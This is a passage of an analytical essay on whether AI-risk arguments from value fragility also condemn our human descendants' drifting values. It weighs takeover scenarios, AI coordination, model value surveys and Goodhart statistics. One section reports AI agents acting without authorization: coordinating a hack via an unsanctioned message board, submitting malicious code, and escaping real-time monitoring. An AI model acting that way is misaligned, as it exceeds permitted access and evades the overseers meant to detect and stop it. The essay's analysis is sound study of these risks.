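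That goes too far, since each person could still make a clear claim about their own values. But the AI argument would lose much of its public appeal. It is supposed to give everyone a common reason to worry about AI, and it would also give each listener a reason to worry about the others. Carlsmith reports that when someone asks whose values an AI should have, people who share Yudkowsky's fears reply that we are all about to be killed, and that arguing over this is like fighting over a poisoned banana. That is a good answer if they are right about the danger, but it doesn't depend on the fragility claim.

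### Hanson's warnings about cultural drift

Hanson has warned since 2024 that human culture is in serious trouble, which might suggest that he now accepts the second reply. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, he said in a talk that year that "there's going to be hell to pay". In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024), he worried that our rapid changes in cultural norms are mostly not driven by reason.

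He explains the problem in *Our Big Oops*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Cultures evolve by natural selection, which works only if there is enough variety among them and enough pressure on the unsuccessful ones, relative to how fast cultures and their surroundings change. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures. The world's population doubled about once every thousand years, and when a culture went wrong, war, famine or disease soon let its neighbours replace it. Today the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, elites everywhere share much the same culture, and cultures hardly ever die. Activists also push for large changes that have little to do with whether a culture will last.

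Hanson thinks falling birth rates are the clearest sign of trouble. He expects that if present trends continue, the world's population and economy will peak and then shrink, and innovation will stop. Small religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, which have been doubling about every twenty years, would come to dominate the world within a few centuries. They would then grow rich and peaceful and begin to drift too.

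That forecast is gloomy, but it doesn't describe a worthless future. Hanson asks whether cultures are *adaptive*, meaning roughly that they can last and spread. One reader of Overcoming Bias objected that "maladaptive" is not the same as "bad". Hanson answered that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs them to last. That's true, though a lineage that lasted by abandoning everything you cared about would achieve nothing for you. But a world of Amish farmers would still contain conscious people who love their families. A shrinking civilization that has stopped innovating also seems unlikely to optimize strongly, so Hanson's forecast gives some reason to doubt the drift claim.

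The warnings weaken his case for the first reply, which relied partly on past changes having gone well, but they don't affect his objection to the AI argument. In *AI is Acceleration*, he repeats the warnings and argues that most worries about AI are worries about the future in general, which AI may bring sooner. Descendants have always changed their values and become strong enough to win most conflicts with their ancestors. He says ancestors would need unprecedented power over their descendants to prevent this.

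His attitude to steering has changed more. In *The End Of Culture*, he recommends replacing accidental cultural change with "deliberate steering". We would have to learn to manage cultures (perhaps starting with companies), build more competent governments, and value adaptiveness more.

But he doesn't want to steer towards the values we have now. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that AIs competing under capitalism could end drift, and he considers laws that tie AIs to human culture an obstacle. Someone who accepts the second reply to protect present-day values would find little comfort in this plan, since a culture that competes well may have few of those values.

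### Good futures that fall far short

Moorhouse and MacAskill defend a milder view, that a human future could be wonderful compared with the present and still achieve only a small fraction of the value it could have had. They measure value on a scale from 0, for extinction with no worthwhile successor, to 1, for the best future we could feasibly reach. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a 50% chance of each.

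They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live as they like, bargaining has replaced war, and animals hardly suffer. Even this world might have a serious flaw that nobody in it noticed. Its people might own digital minds and treat them as mere software. They might live in constant bliss when knowledge and friendship also matter, or work hard for knowledge and friendship when only bliss matters. They might stay in one solar system when they could have filled many galaxies with good lives.

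A simple model shows how such flaws could add up. Suppose a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than 99.9 percent of the others has a value of about 0.48, while one better than three-quarters of them has a value of only 0.034, about a fourteenth as much. Yudkowsky's examples are like futures in which one factor is zero, but in this model most futures lose nearly all their possible value even though no factor is zero.

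The result depends on multiplying the factors. If we averaged them instead, a typical future would score 0.5 and a future at the 99.9th percentile would score about 0.87, so the typical future would be more than half as good as the better one. Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplication with the example of a person whose life is going well except for chronic pain or severe depression. Her life may be closer in wellbeing to an ordinary life than to the best lives. That seems plausible, but it doesn't follow that value works the same way for whole civilizations.

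Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that most plausible moral theories are hard to satisfy. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, even an ideal civilization that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the best possible future, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. A theory that caps value at a low level, and lets good things cancel out bad ones, is much easier to satisfy. They think such theories have serious problems, but a reader who finds it absurd to call a flourishing galaxy a near-total loss may still prefer one.

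This view avoids the regress because it doesn't require anyone to believe that a neighbour with slightly different values is as bad as a paperclip maximizer. But it is easy to misread. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warned that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one may sound barren, even though our own world without its pain and harm might be worth no more. So a person can accept the milder view and keep the no-catastrophe claim, as long as "almost worthless" means hardly worth having rather than just far below the best.

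### How much it matters to avoid an AI catastrophe

Whichever version someone accepts, the less they expect the human future to be worth, the less they should expect to gain by saving it from AI. Suppose that a future controlled by AI is worth 0 on the same scale. Avoiding that future gains 0.6 if a human future is worth 0.6, but only a thirtieth as much if a human future is worth 0.02. A policy that made an AI takeover ten percentage points less likely would gain 0.06 in the first case and 0.002 in the second.

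MacAskill does a similar calculation with numbers close to his own views. He counts AI takeover among the futures worth roughly nothing, and supposes that we have an 80 percent chance of avoiding all such futures. If we do, he supposes, the future will be worth 0.1. Removing the risk entirely would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02. Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, which is 36 times as much.

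This compares the size of the two problems, not how easily we could solve them. MacAskill thinks improving the human future is probably the harder task, so he claims only that the two deserve similar priority. In a discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he noted that if a surviving future is worth 0.1, improving it remains the larger problem as long as existential risk is below 90 percent. In general, improving the future is the larger problem whenever the chance of survival exceeds the value of the surviving future.

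Someone who merely suspects that the human future is in danger should make a smaller adjustment. In the earlier worked example, the optimist and the doubter disagreed about the no-catastrophe claim. The adjustment depends on how likely they think a good human future is *if the fragility claim is true*, because that is when a future controlled by AI would be worthless. After hearing the parity objection, the optimist puts this probability at about 0.73 and the doubter at about 0.23. If a good human future is worth 0.6 and a ruined one 0.02, the expected gain from avoiding the AI future is about 0.44 for her and 0.15 for him. The doubter thinks our descendants would probably ruin the future, but preventing an AI takeover is still worth about a quarter of what it would be if he were sure they wouldn't.

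These numbers are fractions of the best possible future. If that future would contain trillions of trillions of happy lives, 0.02 of it is still enormous. A person who accepts the second reply has strong reason to spend more effort on improving the human future and relatively less on preventing AI takeover. This doesn't mean they should care less about AI than about road safety, for example.

The calculations also leave out the people who are alive now. If an AI takeover killed all eight billion of them, that would be a catastrophe whatever our distant descendants would have done with the universe. So would the loss of the children and grandchildren who would have lived before human values drifted very far. MacAskill says that special obligations to people in the present generally favour work on avoiding catastrophe. A Neanderthal who was about to be killed had a good reason to resist, even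 though one of Carlsmith's readers may be right that the Neanderthals' disappearance is hardly evidence that the world's history has been less valuable in the long run.

This is the best reason for someone who accepts the second reply to keep worrying about AI. It requires evidence that AI systems would kill people, and it doesn't apply to a takeover that left everyone alive and comfortable. It also gives more weight to AI's possible benefits for people now alive. An AI that could cure the diseases that will otherwise kill many of them would add almost nothing to the value of a future lasting billions of years, but its benefits are large compared with eight billion lives.

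## Third reply: find a difference between AI and our descendants

Anyone who wants to keep both the fragility claim and an ordinary confidence in our descendants has to reject the drift claim. To do that, they need a relevant difference between our descendants and AI systems. Some differences are easy to find, such as that only our descendants will have grandparents, but it is much harder to find one that explains why the argument applies to machines and not to people.

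### Four tests for a relevant difference

A proposed difference should pass four tests:

1. It is *real*. The machines and the descendants will in fact differ in this way.
2. It is *one-sided*. Whatever protects the future in one case is missing in the other.
3. It is *relevant*. It affects how the future would lose its value, either by making the agents' values less ruinous or by keeping the agents from optimizing strongly.
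4. It has *independent support*. There is some reason to believe in it apart from the wish to escape the objection.

The difference between trout and whales passes all four. Trout are fish and whales aren't, and the argument about gills depends on being a fish. Biologists also had good reasons to call whales mammals, such as their lungs and the milk they give their young, before anyone needed to defend the argument about trout.

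A difference that fails the fourth test is *ad hoc*. Anselm could have answered Gaunilo by saying that his proof works for everything except islands. That would have blocked the objection, but people can defend any argument this way, however bad, so the answer gives us no reason to trust the proof. An ad hoc difference may turn out to be real, but the objection stands until someone finds evidence for it.

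A defender might reply that our confidence in our descendants is itself evidence that something protects them. The optimist in the earlier worked example did become less sure of the drift claim without knowing what was wrong with it, but she also became less sure of the fragility claim. Her confidence in the human future counts against both claims, so she needs evidence about people or machines before she can conclude that only one claim is wrong.

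### What minds consist of

Hanson concedes three differences between a sudden AI takeover and fast cultural change: the new minds come from engineering rather than from sex and parenting, the change is more sudden, and a single agent is left in charge. He doubts that the first matters much, and by itself it doesn't, because extremal Goodhart depends on what an agent wants and how widely it searches, whatever its brain is made of. The first difference may not last either. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that advanced technology may let some people stay basically human while others enhance their bodies, or upload their minds to computers and then modify themselves into a million different forms.

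Consciousness is a possible exception. If silicon minds can't have experiences, a future full of them would lack one of the three qualities Yudkowsky lists. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Lantz paraphrases several of Hanson's conversations about AI, including one in which Grace raises this worry. Hanson answers that customers who care about it will pay for AIs that seem to have experiences, and that the easiest way to make an AI seem conscious may be to make it conscious. Grace suspects that people might prefer assistants without experiences. They disagree mostly about what customers will buy. A defender who uses consciousness as the relevant difference has to show that silicon can't support it, and Hanson thinks nobody will ever see physical proof either way.

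In another conversation, Hanson suggests that people who favour biological minds treat biology as a proxy for other things they care about, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees. That is a sensible reason to notice what a mind is made of, but anyone defending this reply still has to say what those other things are and show that machines will lack them.

### The speed of change

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, also in Lantz's paraphrase, thinks the rate of change matters most. If each generation changed by 1 percent, people would accept it, even though the changes would eventually add up to a very different future. An abrupt takeover worries him more, partly because we would have less chance to influence whatever replaced us.

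This difference is real only if AI arrives suddenly. Hanson expects human change to speed up too, and AI systems could change slowly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) compares "goal drift" in AI systems that keep adapting after initial training to how people's goals change over a lifetime. An AI that starts with good goals might therefore lose them gradually.

Speed also has little to do with where change ends up. If each generation keeps 99 percent of what the previous one valued and never recovers the rest, about half of the original values remain after 69 generations, or roughly two thousand years, and about 1 percent after 460 generations. Someone who cares about the next billion years should be nearly as worried by this gradual loss as by losing everything in a week.

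A defender can answer that slow change gives people time to notice a loss and reverse it, but this helps only if enough people still hold the older values and have the power to act on them. Each generation judges the latest change by values that have already shifted, and people who have lost the taste for variety won't miss it. Speed matters more for its effect on power, since a system that improves much faster than everything around it may leave nobody able to stop it.

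### One agent in control

Hanson's third difference is the one Carlsmith takes most seriously. He suggests that the alignment problem may have more to do with who holds power than with what anyone values. People didn't share a common set of goals before AI either. They have lived together helped by checks and balances, incentives, hard limits on what anyone can do by force and, to some extent, shared moral norms. Under this arrangement, we don't have to find out what our neighbours would do with unlimited power.

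Yudkowsky thinks an AI that refuses correction would need to want exactly what we would want on reflection, so that it would be safe to let it optimize all the galaxies without human input. Carlsmith doubts that any given human would meet that standard. The standard is so demanding because of the power involved, and nobody applies it to people who can't take over.

This difference is clearly relevant, since an agent that others can stop is not free to push the world to an extreme. The human side of it also has independent support, because no person or group has ever ruled the whole world. But it separates AI from our descendants only if two forecasts are right, that a single AI would gain control and that no human would.

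Grace lists the usual reasons to expect AI systems to pursue goals: they would be valuable, training may produce them by accident, and any system with some goals may pursue them more consistently over time. These reasons don't show that one system will dominate the rest. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, worries that AI could help one person or a small group seize control. A defender who relies on this difference has to fear that person or group about as much as a machine whose values differ from ours just as much.

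Many AIs might also keep one another in check. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge calls this "AI polytheism" and asks what a world of perhaps trillions of competing systems would be like. If no system can improve itself fast enough to escape the others' checks, AIs would face some of the same limits as people do.

### Whether AIs would act together

Rival AIs could still unite against us. The commenter who compared AIs with clever people, who never band together against everyone else, also told Carlsmith that takeover stories often go wrong by treating many copies of an AI as one character. In a story by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, for example, "Alex" is sometimes a single copy of a model and sometimes the whole coalition of copies. The commenter also concluded that an AI whose job is to catch deception in other AIs has no special reason to switch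 sides, because it need not think of itself as a machine at war with humans.

The comparison with clever people is a good answer to anyone who assumes that machines will side with machines. It works less well for copies of one model, which have the same training and probably much the same goals. A thousand copies with a shared aim may trust one another far more easily than a thousand ambitious strangers would. So the commenter's argument is strongest if there are many different models from competing developers.

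Carlsmith argues that the problem remains even there. Yudkowsky expects powerful AIs to make deals with one another, while humans have almost nothing to trade and no way to defend themselves. A wide variety of AI values also doesn't make it likely that some AI will share ours. If only a very small range of values leads to a good future, as the extremal Goodhart argument implies, adding more AIs is like throwing more badly aimed darts at a tiny target. Carlsmith concludes that goodness needs enough power behind it to protect it, though not a dictator's power.

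A small share of power might be enough for people to get nearly everything they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a multimillionaire who wants every known Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He could acquire most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because other collectors would rather have his money. Similarly, people with ordinary tastes could build their utopia in the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to utilitarians, and both groups would be nearly satisfied. But this works only for people who own something and whose bargains others respect.

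Carlsmith's condition applies to our descendants too. A balance of power among people who no longer care about anything we value would protect them from one another without protecting our values. It would still do some good, because extremal Goodhart has less force when nobody can push the world to an extreme. But rivalry can also push the world to an extreme, and Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that evolutionary forces, rather than anybody's decisions, may settle the long-term future. Divided power is therefore a good reason to reject the drift claim, but it isn't enough to show that our descendants' future will be good, because that also requires some of them to keep caring about enough of what we value.

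### The property and lives of older people

Hanson thinks a whole world of successors is more likely than a single AI to let older people keep what they own. If he's right, this is mainly a reason to be less afraid that our descendants will rob or kill us. It bears only indirectly on the value of the future. A retired person with savings can still pay for the music and schools she believes in, so her values keep some influence while she lives. After she dies, her money passes to people whose values have changed from hers.

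Younger people have reasons to respect the old that machines may lack. They expect to grow old themselves and will want the same protection, and most of them love their parents. This difference isn't ad hoc. These reasons could weaken if medicine abolished old age or families became much less important, but either would be a large change in human life.

AIs that own property would have some reason to uphold the courts that protect it. But they might not need to protect human owners too, so we could lose our property without a dramatic seizure. In the Future of Life Institute's *How humans could lose power without an AI takeover*, the computer scientist David Duvenaud discusses how property rights could erode.

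In the LessWrong thread on Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader argued that almost no competent human wants everybody dead, whereas an AI that had taken over would have unpredictable goals, many of which would lead to human extinction. Another replied that no human has ever had that much power, since past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, and that Hitler might have killed more than 95 percent of humanity if he could have replaced anyone at will.

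The first commenter answered that once people's physical needs are met, most of what they want concerns other people. Whether they want unconditional love or want everyone to cower, they need other humans around. The second commenter thought a dictator might find AI companions just as satisfying, or more so. That is possible but speculative, since few people have had the chance to choose AI companions over friends, and what we know of human psychology favours the first commenter. The first commenter also noted that a tyranny with survivors can improve some day, whereas extinction is permanent. So the difference does have some bearing on the long-term future, but it comes from what human beings are like rather than from how many of them share power.

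### Shared biology and upbringing

Our descendants will probably have bodies and brains much like ours, and will grow up among people. In Lantz's account, Grace suggests that this preserves a core of human values, such as happiness, while the means of pursuing them change. Hanson replies that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that we are bad at telling which of our goals are fundamental. He asks, for example, whether people want sex in order to have babies or babies in order to have sex.

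Mowshowitz says he would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilization that had the values of China in 2000 BC. He thinks the same of most past cultures, which he attributes to the way biological humans work. This is some evidence for similarity, but it is one modern man's guess about how those values would turn out on a scale no ancient society approached.

Upbringing distinguishes our descendants from AI less clearly than biology does. Hanson observes that we press children to act as if they shared our values until they do, and he expects companies to treat AIs similarly. AI will also affect human upbringing. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model how norms change in a population that uses AI frequently, and they warn that an AI whose values do not adapt could lock people's existing values in place. If children learn partly from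 machines, AI and our descendants will influence each other.

Defenders of the AI argument sometimes appeal to Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, quoted by the philosopher Müller, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The thesis covers all possible agents, including possible humans, so it can't distinguish AI from our descendants. Defenders have to show that human biology narrows the range of goals people are likely to have far more than AI training narrows the range for machines.

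Davidson gives a reason to think so. We know that most people like happiness, games, love and friendship, but we know much less about what future AIs will want. Even if AIs have better values on average, the wider range of values they might have could make the dangerous ones worse. As an invented example, suppose we score agents' values by how good a future they would produce. People average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, AIs average 60 with a standard deviation of 30, and only agents below 40 would seize power. If the scores follow bell curves, the humans who would seize power average about 35, and the AIs who would do so average about 22.

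Davidson nevertheless leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He says that whether an agent seizes power probably depends more on its respect for law and cooperation than on how good its long-term aims are, so a takeover is weaker evidence of bad aims than one would infer from the numbers. He adds that developers reward AIs for kindness, whereas evolution often rewarded cruelty, and that a person who seizes absolute power is likely to be unusually self-obsessed. He calls the note rough and is unsure of its conclusion. One reader objected that AI training often produces goals the trainers never wanted. But the comparison is useful because it gives the human and the AI equal power. It suggests that a ruler's being human would not, by itself, protect us much from bad rule, though a person who seized absolute power would hardly be typical of our descendants.

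More generally, Carlsmith grants that humans resemble one another in ways that AIs don't, but says nobody has shown that this resemblance is enough to stop extremal Goodhart. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* quotes his contrast between classical and negative utilitarians, who think alike but want opposite extremes, as part of a case for fearing AI. A defender who uses that case can't also rely on human similarity to protect our descendants without explaining why it would work for them when it fails for us.

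One explanation might be that selfish desires *saturate*. People who have all the comfort they want may spend the rest of their wealth on others, which would bring their aims closer together. Moorhouse and MacAskill find only weak support for this. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. They give away only around $50 billion a year, or about 6 percent of that income. Carlsmith adds that if saturation solves the problem for people, developers might be able to build AIs whose desires saturate too. More generally, he thinks that if extremal Goodhart doesn't apply to the differences between humans, we may learn from the reason how far it applies to various kinds of AI.

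### Convergence on reflection

When Carlsmith calls it "convenient" to suppose that human beings would agree on reflection, he comes close to calling the idea ad hoc. The third reply also needs a kind of convergence that holds for humans but not for AI. Aaronson mentions a book by Rebecca Goldstein in which Plato returns to the present day and readily accepts modern views about women and race. Aaronson thinks the real Plato might be disoriented at first but could find our world ordinary after a decade. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson answers that many people would expect this only because Plato is human, and would not expect it of minds in general. These people have to believe both that AI would wander out of bounds and that some human core would keep our descendants within bounds, whatever their technology and culture. Hanson adds that AI will start out on the path we are already on.

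Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons to doubt that people would converge. We agree today about health and wealth largely because they help with almost any goal. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values satisfied preferences both want better medicine, but with enough technology the first may aim for undifferentiated bliss that contains few preferences. Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after a long conflict with the US government, when its president reported a revelation on the subject. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

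We have also done very little moral reflection so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that two people who set out from the same place in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles.

If there are objective moral truths and careful thought reveals them, a sufficiently intelligent AI could discover them too, so humans would not be alone in converging on them. A defender could reply that humans would act on these truths and AIs would not. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think the correct morality might strike most people as alien, and those people might not be moved by it or might prefer not to learn it.

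If there are no such truths, something else has to lead people to agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that ethics has many "free parameters", questions that the rest of a moral view leaves open. Even two convinced classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. They doubt that shared human preferences could settle such questions. People must also decide how to reflect, for example how much to trust intuitions that conflict with a simple theory. So the third reply needs something that would lead all humans to agree but would not have the same effect on machines that have learned from human writing. Shared biology might do this, but that claim would need its own evidence.

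Our descendants would also have to actually reflect. The drift claim is about change that does not come from reflection, and people who *would* agree after a million years of thought may never do that thinking. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the example of buying a birthday present for your partner. You may suspect that after endless reflection you would decide to spend the money on strangers, and still buy the present. If our descendants act on their unreflective values in the same way, the agreement they would have reached through reflection won't protect the future.

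### How the candidates do

| Difference | Real? | One-sided? | Relevant? | Independent support? | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What minds consist of | Yes | For now | Only if silicon minds lack experiences | Not for the lack of experiences | AI as such |
| Speed of change | If AI arrives suddenly | Partly | Mainly through its effect on power | Disputed | One scenario |
| One agent in control, or many | If one AI pulls far ahead | If no human takes control | Yes | Good for people, disputed for AI | One scenario |
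| Respect for older people's property and lives | Probably | Partly | Mainly to the fear of being killed | Some | Partly AI as such, partly the scenario |
| Shared biology and upbringing | Yes | Biology for now, upbringing only partly | Yes, if the similarity is great enough | For the similarity, not for its being enough | AI as such |
| Convergence on reflection | Unknown | Only if AIs do not converge too | Yes, if people act on it | Little | AI as such |

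No proposed difference between AI and our descendants passes every test unconditionally. Differences intrinsic to AI would hold however AI arrives, but they are either irrelevant or too weakly supported to justify the reply on their own. The difference in the balance of power does best, but it depends on one AI taking control.

A defender who relies on it therefore has to argue for that scenario. In the worked example, AI had a 0.6 probability of meeting the conditions of the fragility claim. If only a takeover by a single system would meet them, this figure can't exceed the probability of such a takeover. Hanson puts the chance of foom at much less than 0.01, so unless he expects a single system to take over in some other way, the target argument gives him almost no reason to expect a catastrophe. Yudkowsky thinks such a takeover is the likely outcome, so he can keep the 0.6.

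A better candidate than the number of agents is whether people who share enough of our values will keep enough power to protect them. Trillions of competing AIs could leave humans with no power, while a single human ruler might leave room for much of what we value. For our descendants, meeting this condition requires much less than convergence, because some of them could forget what we cared about as long as others did not and could defend their share. The condition is less one-sided than foom, since a world of many AIs could also meet it if humans kept something to bargain with. It could also fail without AI, if everyone's values drifted in the same direction.

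## How large the value differences are and how much they matter

### Forty years of change in human values

In recent decades, people's values have not all drifted in the same direction, though in principle they could. The World Values Survey has polled people on religion, family, politics and morals since 1981, and by 2022 it had covered 76 countries more than once, with about 406,000 respondents. On 27 of 40 values, the national averages moved further apart over that period. The spread of those averages (their standard deviation) grew by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61 percent on euthanasia and 42 percent on whether children should learn obedience.

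When their countries were first surveyed, 39 percent of Australians and 32 percent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest round for each country, the figures were 18 percent and 49 percent. Most of the divergence is between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. The divergence has slowed over time, and countries in the same region have become more alike.

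These figures fit Hanson's assumption that human culture is plastic. They also make it a little less likely that every society will lose the same value at once, which matters if a good future requires only that some people keep caring about what we care about. But the largest changes concern sex, death and authority in the family. Nobody asked the respondents whether they would mind living the same perfect day for ever, or whether it would matter to them if other people felt nothing. The answers also show that Australians changed their minds about divorce but not why, so we can't tell from them whether the change came from drift or reflection.

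### Language models on the same scale

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 large language models with about 95,000 people who answered the survey between 2017 and 2022. They put 150,000 queries to each model across 625 scenarios, and scored models and people on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as power, benevolence and tradition. The two most dissimilar countries were 0.484 apart on the resulting scale, and most models were further than that from even their nearest country. About 92 percent of the squared gap came from a difference in average answers, and the rest from how much the answers varied.

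This sounds more alarming than it is, because averaging over a whole country cancels out most of the differences between individuals. Zhang and colleagues also give a simpler measure, on which the average distance between human beings is 0.527. Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.608 from the human average, GPT-5 was 0.974 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.505. Hunyuan-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Tencent, was only 0.410 away, which is less than the average distance between human beings. These results give some support to the premise that AI systems will have values that differ from ours, but the difference varies almost fourfold between models. It also changes from one release of a model to the next, so these figures will soon be out of date.

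A single distance doesn't show which values differ. Nine of the twelve models that Zhang and colleagues class as closed-source came closest to a human type they call the "Dynamic Challenger". About a tenth of the survey's respondents belong to this type, which scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Stimulation in Schwartz's scheme means excitement, novelty and challenge, so these models' answers don't resemble those of Yudkowsky's mind without boredom. The type's high score on power is more worrying, though the models' scores on power were among the easiest to change by describing a different situation in the prompt. Their scores on benevolence and universalism, the values closest to sympathy, hardly changed.

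### Answers that depend on the task

Any such score indicates what a model would pursue only if it stays much the same when the model's task changes. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options from five models. They sometimes asked the question directly and sometimes had the model choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

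In one experiment, models chose among 50 outcomes of many different kinds. They ranked the broad categories in much the same order whatever they were writing, but the rates at which they would trade one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. The writing task most affected choices about harm, self-preservation and fairness between groups, which are the most important for safety.

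The bare question doesn't reveal a model's real values either. In a second experiment, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as having "better vibes" or a more interesting culture. All five models favoured the rich countries of the Global North more when answering the bare question than on average across the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context. Its country preferences changed significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between tasks, compared with 15 for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model.

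Earlier work had suggested that models' preferences were more stable. Trhlik and colleagues report that Mantas Mazeika and others collected choices among 500 outcomes from 23 models and found that the models' preferences became more coherent with scale. Those preferences remained stable under rewording and translation into seven languages, but Mazeika's group had not varied the task.

Models' choices between concrete actions also seem steadier than their statements of attitude. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found, across ten American and Chinese models, that rewording the prompt moderately affected the values they professed but hardly changed their choices in decision tasks. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark built from short scenarios, found that models made the same choice 90 to 97 percent of the time whether or not they reasoned at length first. In an earlier study by the same researchers,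 which asked models directly about their attitudes, switching languages changed the answers more than switching models did.

So today's models have fairly stable broad priorities but unstable exchange rates. The fragility claim is about an agent that pursues one settled set of values to the limit. A model whose exchange rate for lives is twice as high in a video script as in a news article doesn't have settled values. A more powerful successor might, and it could matter a great deal which values it settles on, because exchange rates determine what an optimizer gives up to get more of something else.

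### Unauthorized actions and the rule of law

AI agents can act quite differently from what models' questionnaire answers suggest. In the summer of 2026, AI agents acted without authorization against real organisations' systems, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*.

Hanson expects law to restrain AIs whether or not they share our morals. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that people obey the law mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, and that AIs can be kept in line in much the same way. He allows that AIs might deceive us "when they can get away with it", but says humans do too, which is why we test and monitor them. A little unauthorized behaviour is therefore unsurprising on his view. AISI had also given its agents open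 internet access and switched off some safety filters, and it has found no real-world harm.

His confidence in monitoring is harder to maintain. He says that the organisations supplying AIs usually watch and test them in great detail, because doing so is cheap and they are liable for any damage. Testing AI systems is AISI's job, yet it had no monitoring designed to follow this evaluation in real time and learned of the activity from a general security alert. A human reviewer rejected the malicious code that one agent had submitted to a public software project, but AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

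Hanson also thinks that people who want to revolt hold back because revolts are hard to coordinate. METR describes OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. This was far from a revolution, but it suggests that coordination may be easier for AI agents than for people. Law can still govern the companies, which have money and reputations to lose. It can govern the agents only while someone can detect what they are doing and stop them. That would no longer be possible with an agent able to optimize strongly in the sense of the fragility claim.

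### When the loss is in proportion to the difference

Suppose we knew exactly how far an agent's values were from ours. To know how much it mattered, we would also need to know how the loss grows with the distance, and statistics offers a simple model of this. Imagine a large set of possible futures. Let V be the value of a future by our lights and M its value by the agent's, with each scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation r between them measures how far the agent agrees with us. If V and M are jointly normal (they follow bell curves and are related linearly), then among futures to which the agent gives the score m, the expected true value is

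E[V | M = m] = r × m.

Suppose the agent picks its favourite from a million futures. The highest of a million draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected true value of the agent's choice is 4.86r. That is about 4.4 when r is 0.9 and 2.4 when r is 0.5. Choosing for ourselves would have got us 4.86, so we lose a tenth of the possible gain when r is 0.9 and half when r is 0.5. A future with a value of 2.4 is still better than about 99 percent of those on offer.

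In this model the fragility claim is false, and harder optimization is good for us. If the agent chose from a billion futures, its favourite would score about 6.1 by its own values, and at r = 0.5 we could expect that future to score about 3.0 by ours.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove that in this case, among futures scoring above a threshold, the correlation between score and true value falls towards zero as the threshold rises. Yet the expected true value of those futures keeps rising in proportion to the threshold. They call this "benign" Goodhart, and it bears directly on extremal Goodhart. Similarly, height may be a poor guide to which professional basketball player is best, though nearly all the players are taller and better at the game than the rest of us.

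This exposes a gap in the argument for the fragility claim. In Carlsmith's version, the premise is that the two rankings stop agreeing at the extreme, and the conclusion is that the top choice is about as good as a random one. In the normal case, the premise is true in the sense that scores hardly distinguish the best futures from one another, but the conclusion is false. A defender also has to show that the highest-scoring futures are no better than the rest, and whether that is true depends on how the agent's errors are distributed.

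### When a small error ruins the choice

In the normal model, huge errors are so rare that a very high score nearly always reflects substantial real value. Extreme values are much more common in many other quantities, such as wealth, where plenty of people have thousands of times the average. Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. When the sum of a normally distributed quantity and a heavy-tailed one is enormous, the heavy-tailed one usually accounts for nearly all of it.

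Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the agent's score as true value plus an independent error. They prove that if the error has a much heavier tail than true value, then as the agent insists on higher scores, the expected true value of what it accepts falls back to the average of the whole set, so selection achieves nothing. If the error's tail is light enough, expected true value instead rises without limit.

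An example shows how small the error can be. Scores and true values have a correlation of 0.99, so the two rankings look almost identical. The errors are normal in one version, while in the other they have the same standard deviation but follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails. The table gives the approximate expected true value of the agent's favourite in each version.

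| Futures to choose from | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 million | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| 1 billion | 6.0 | 0.04 |

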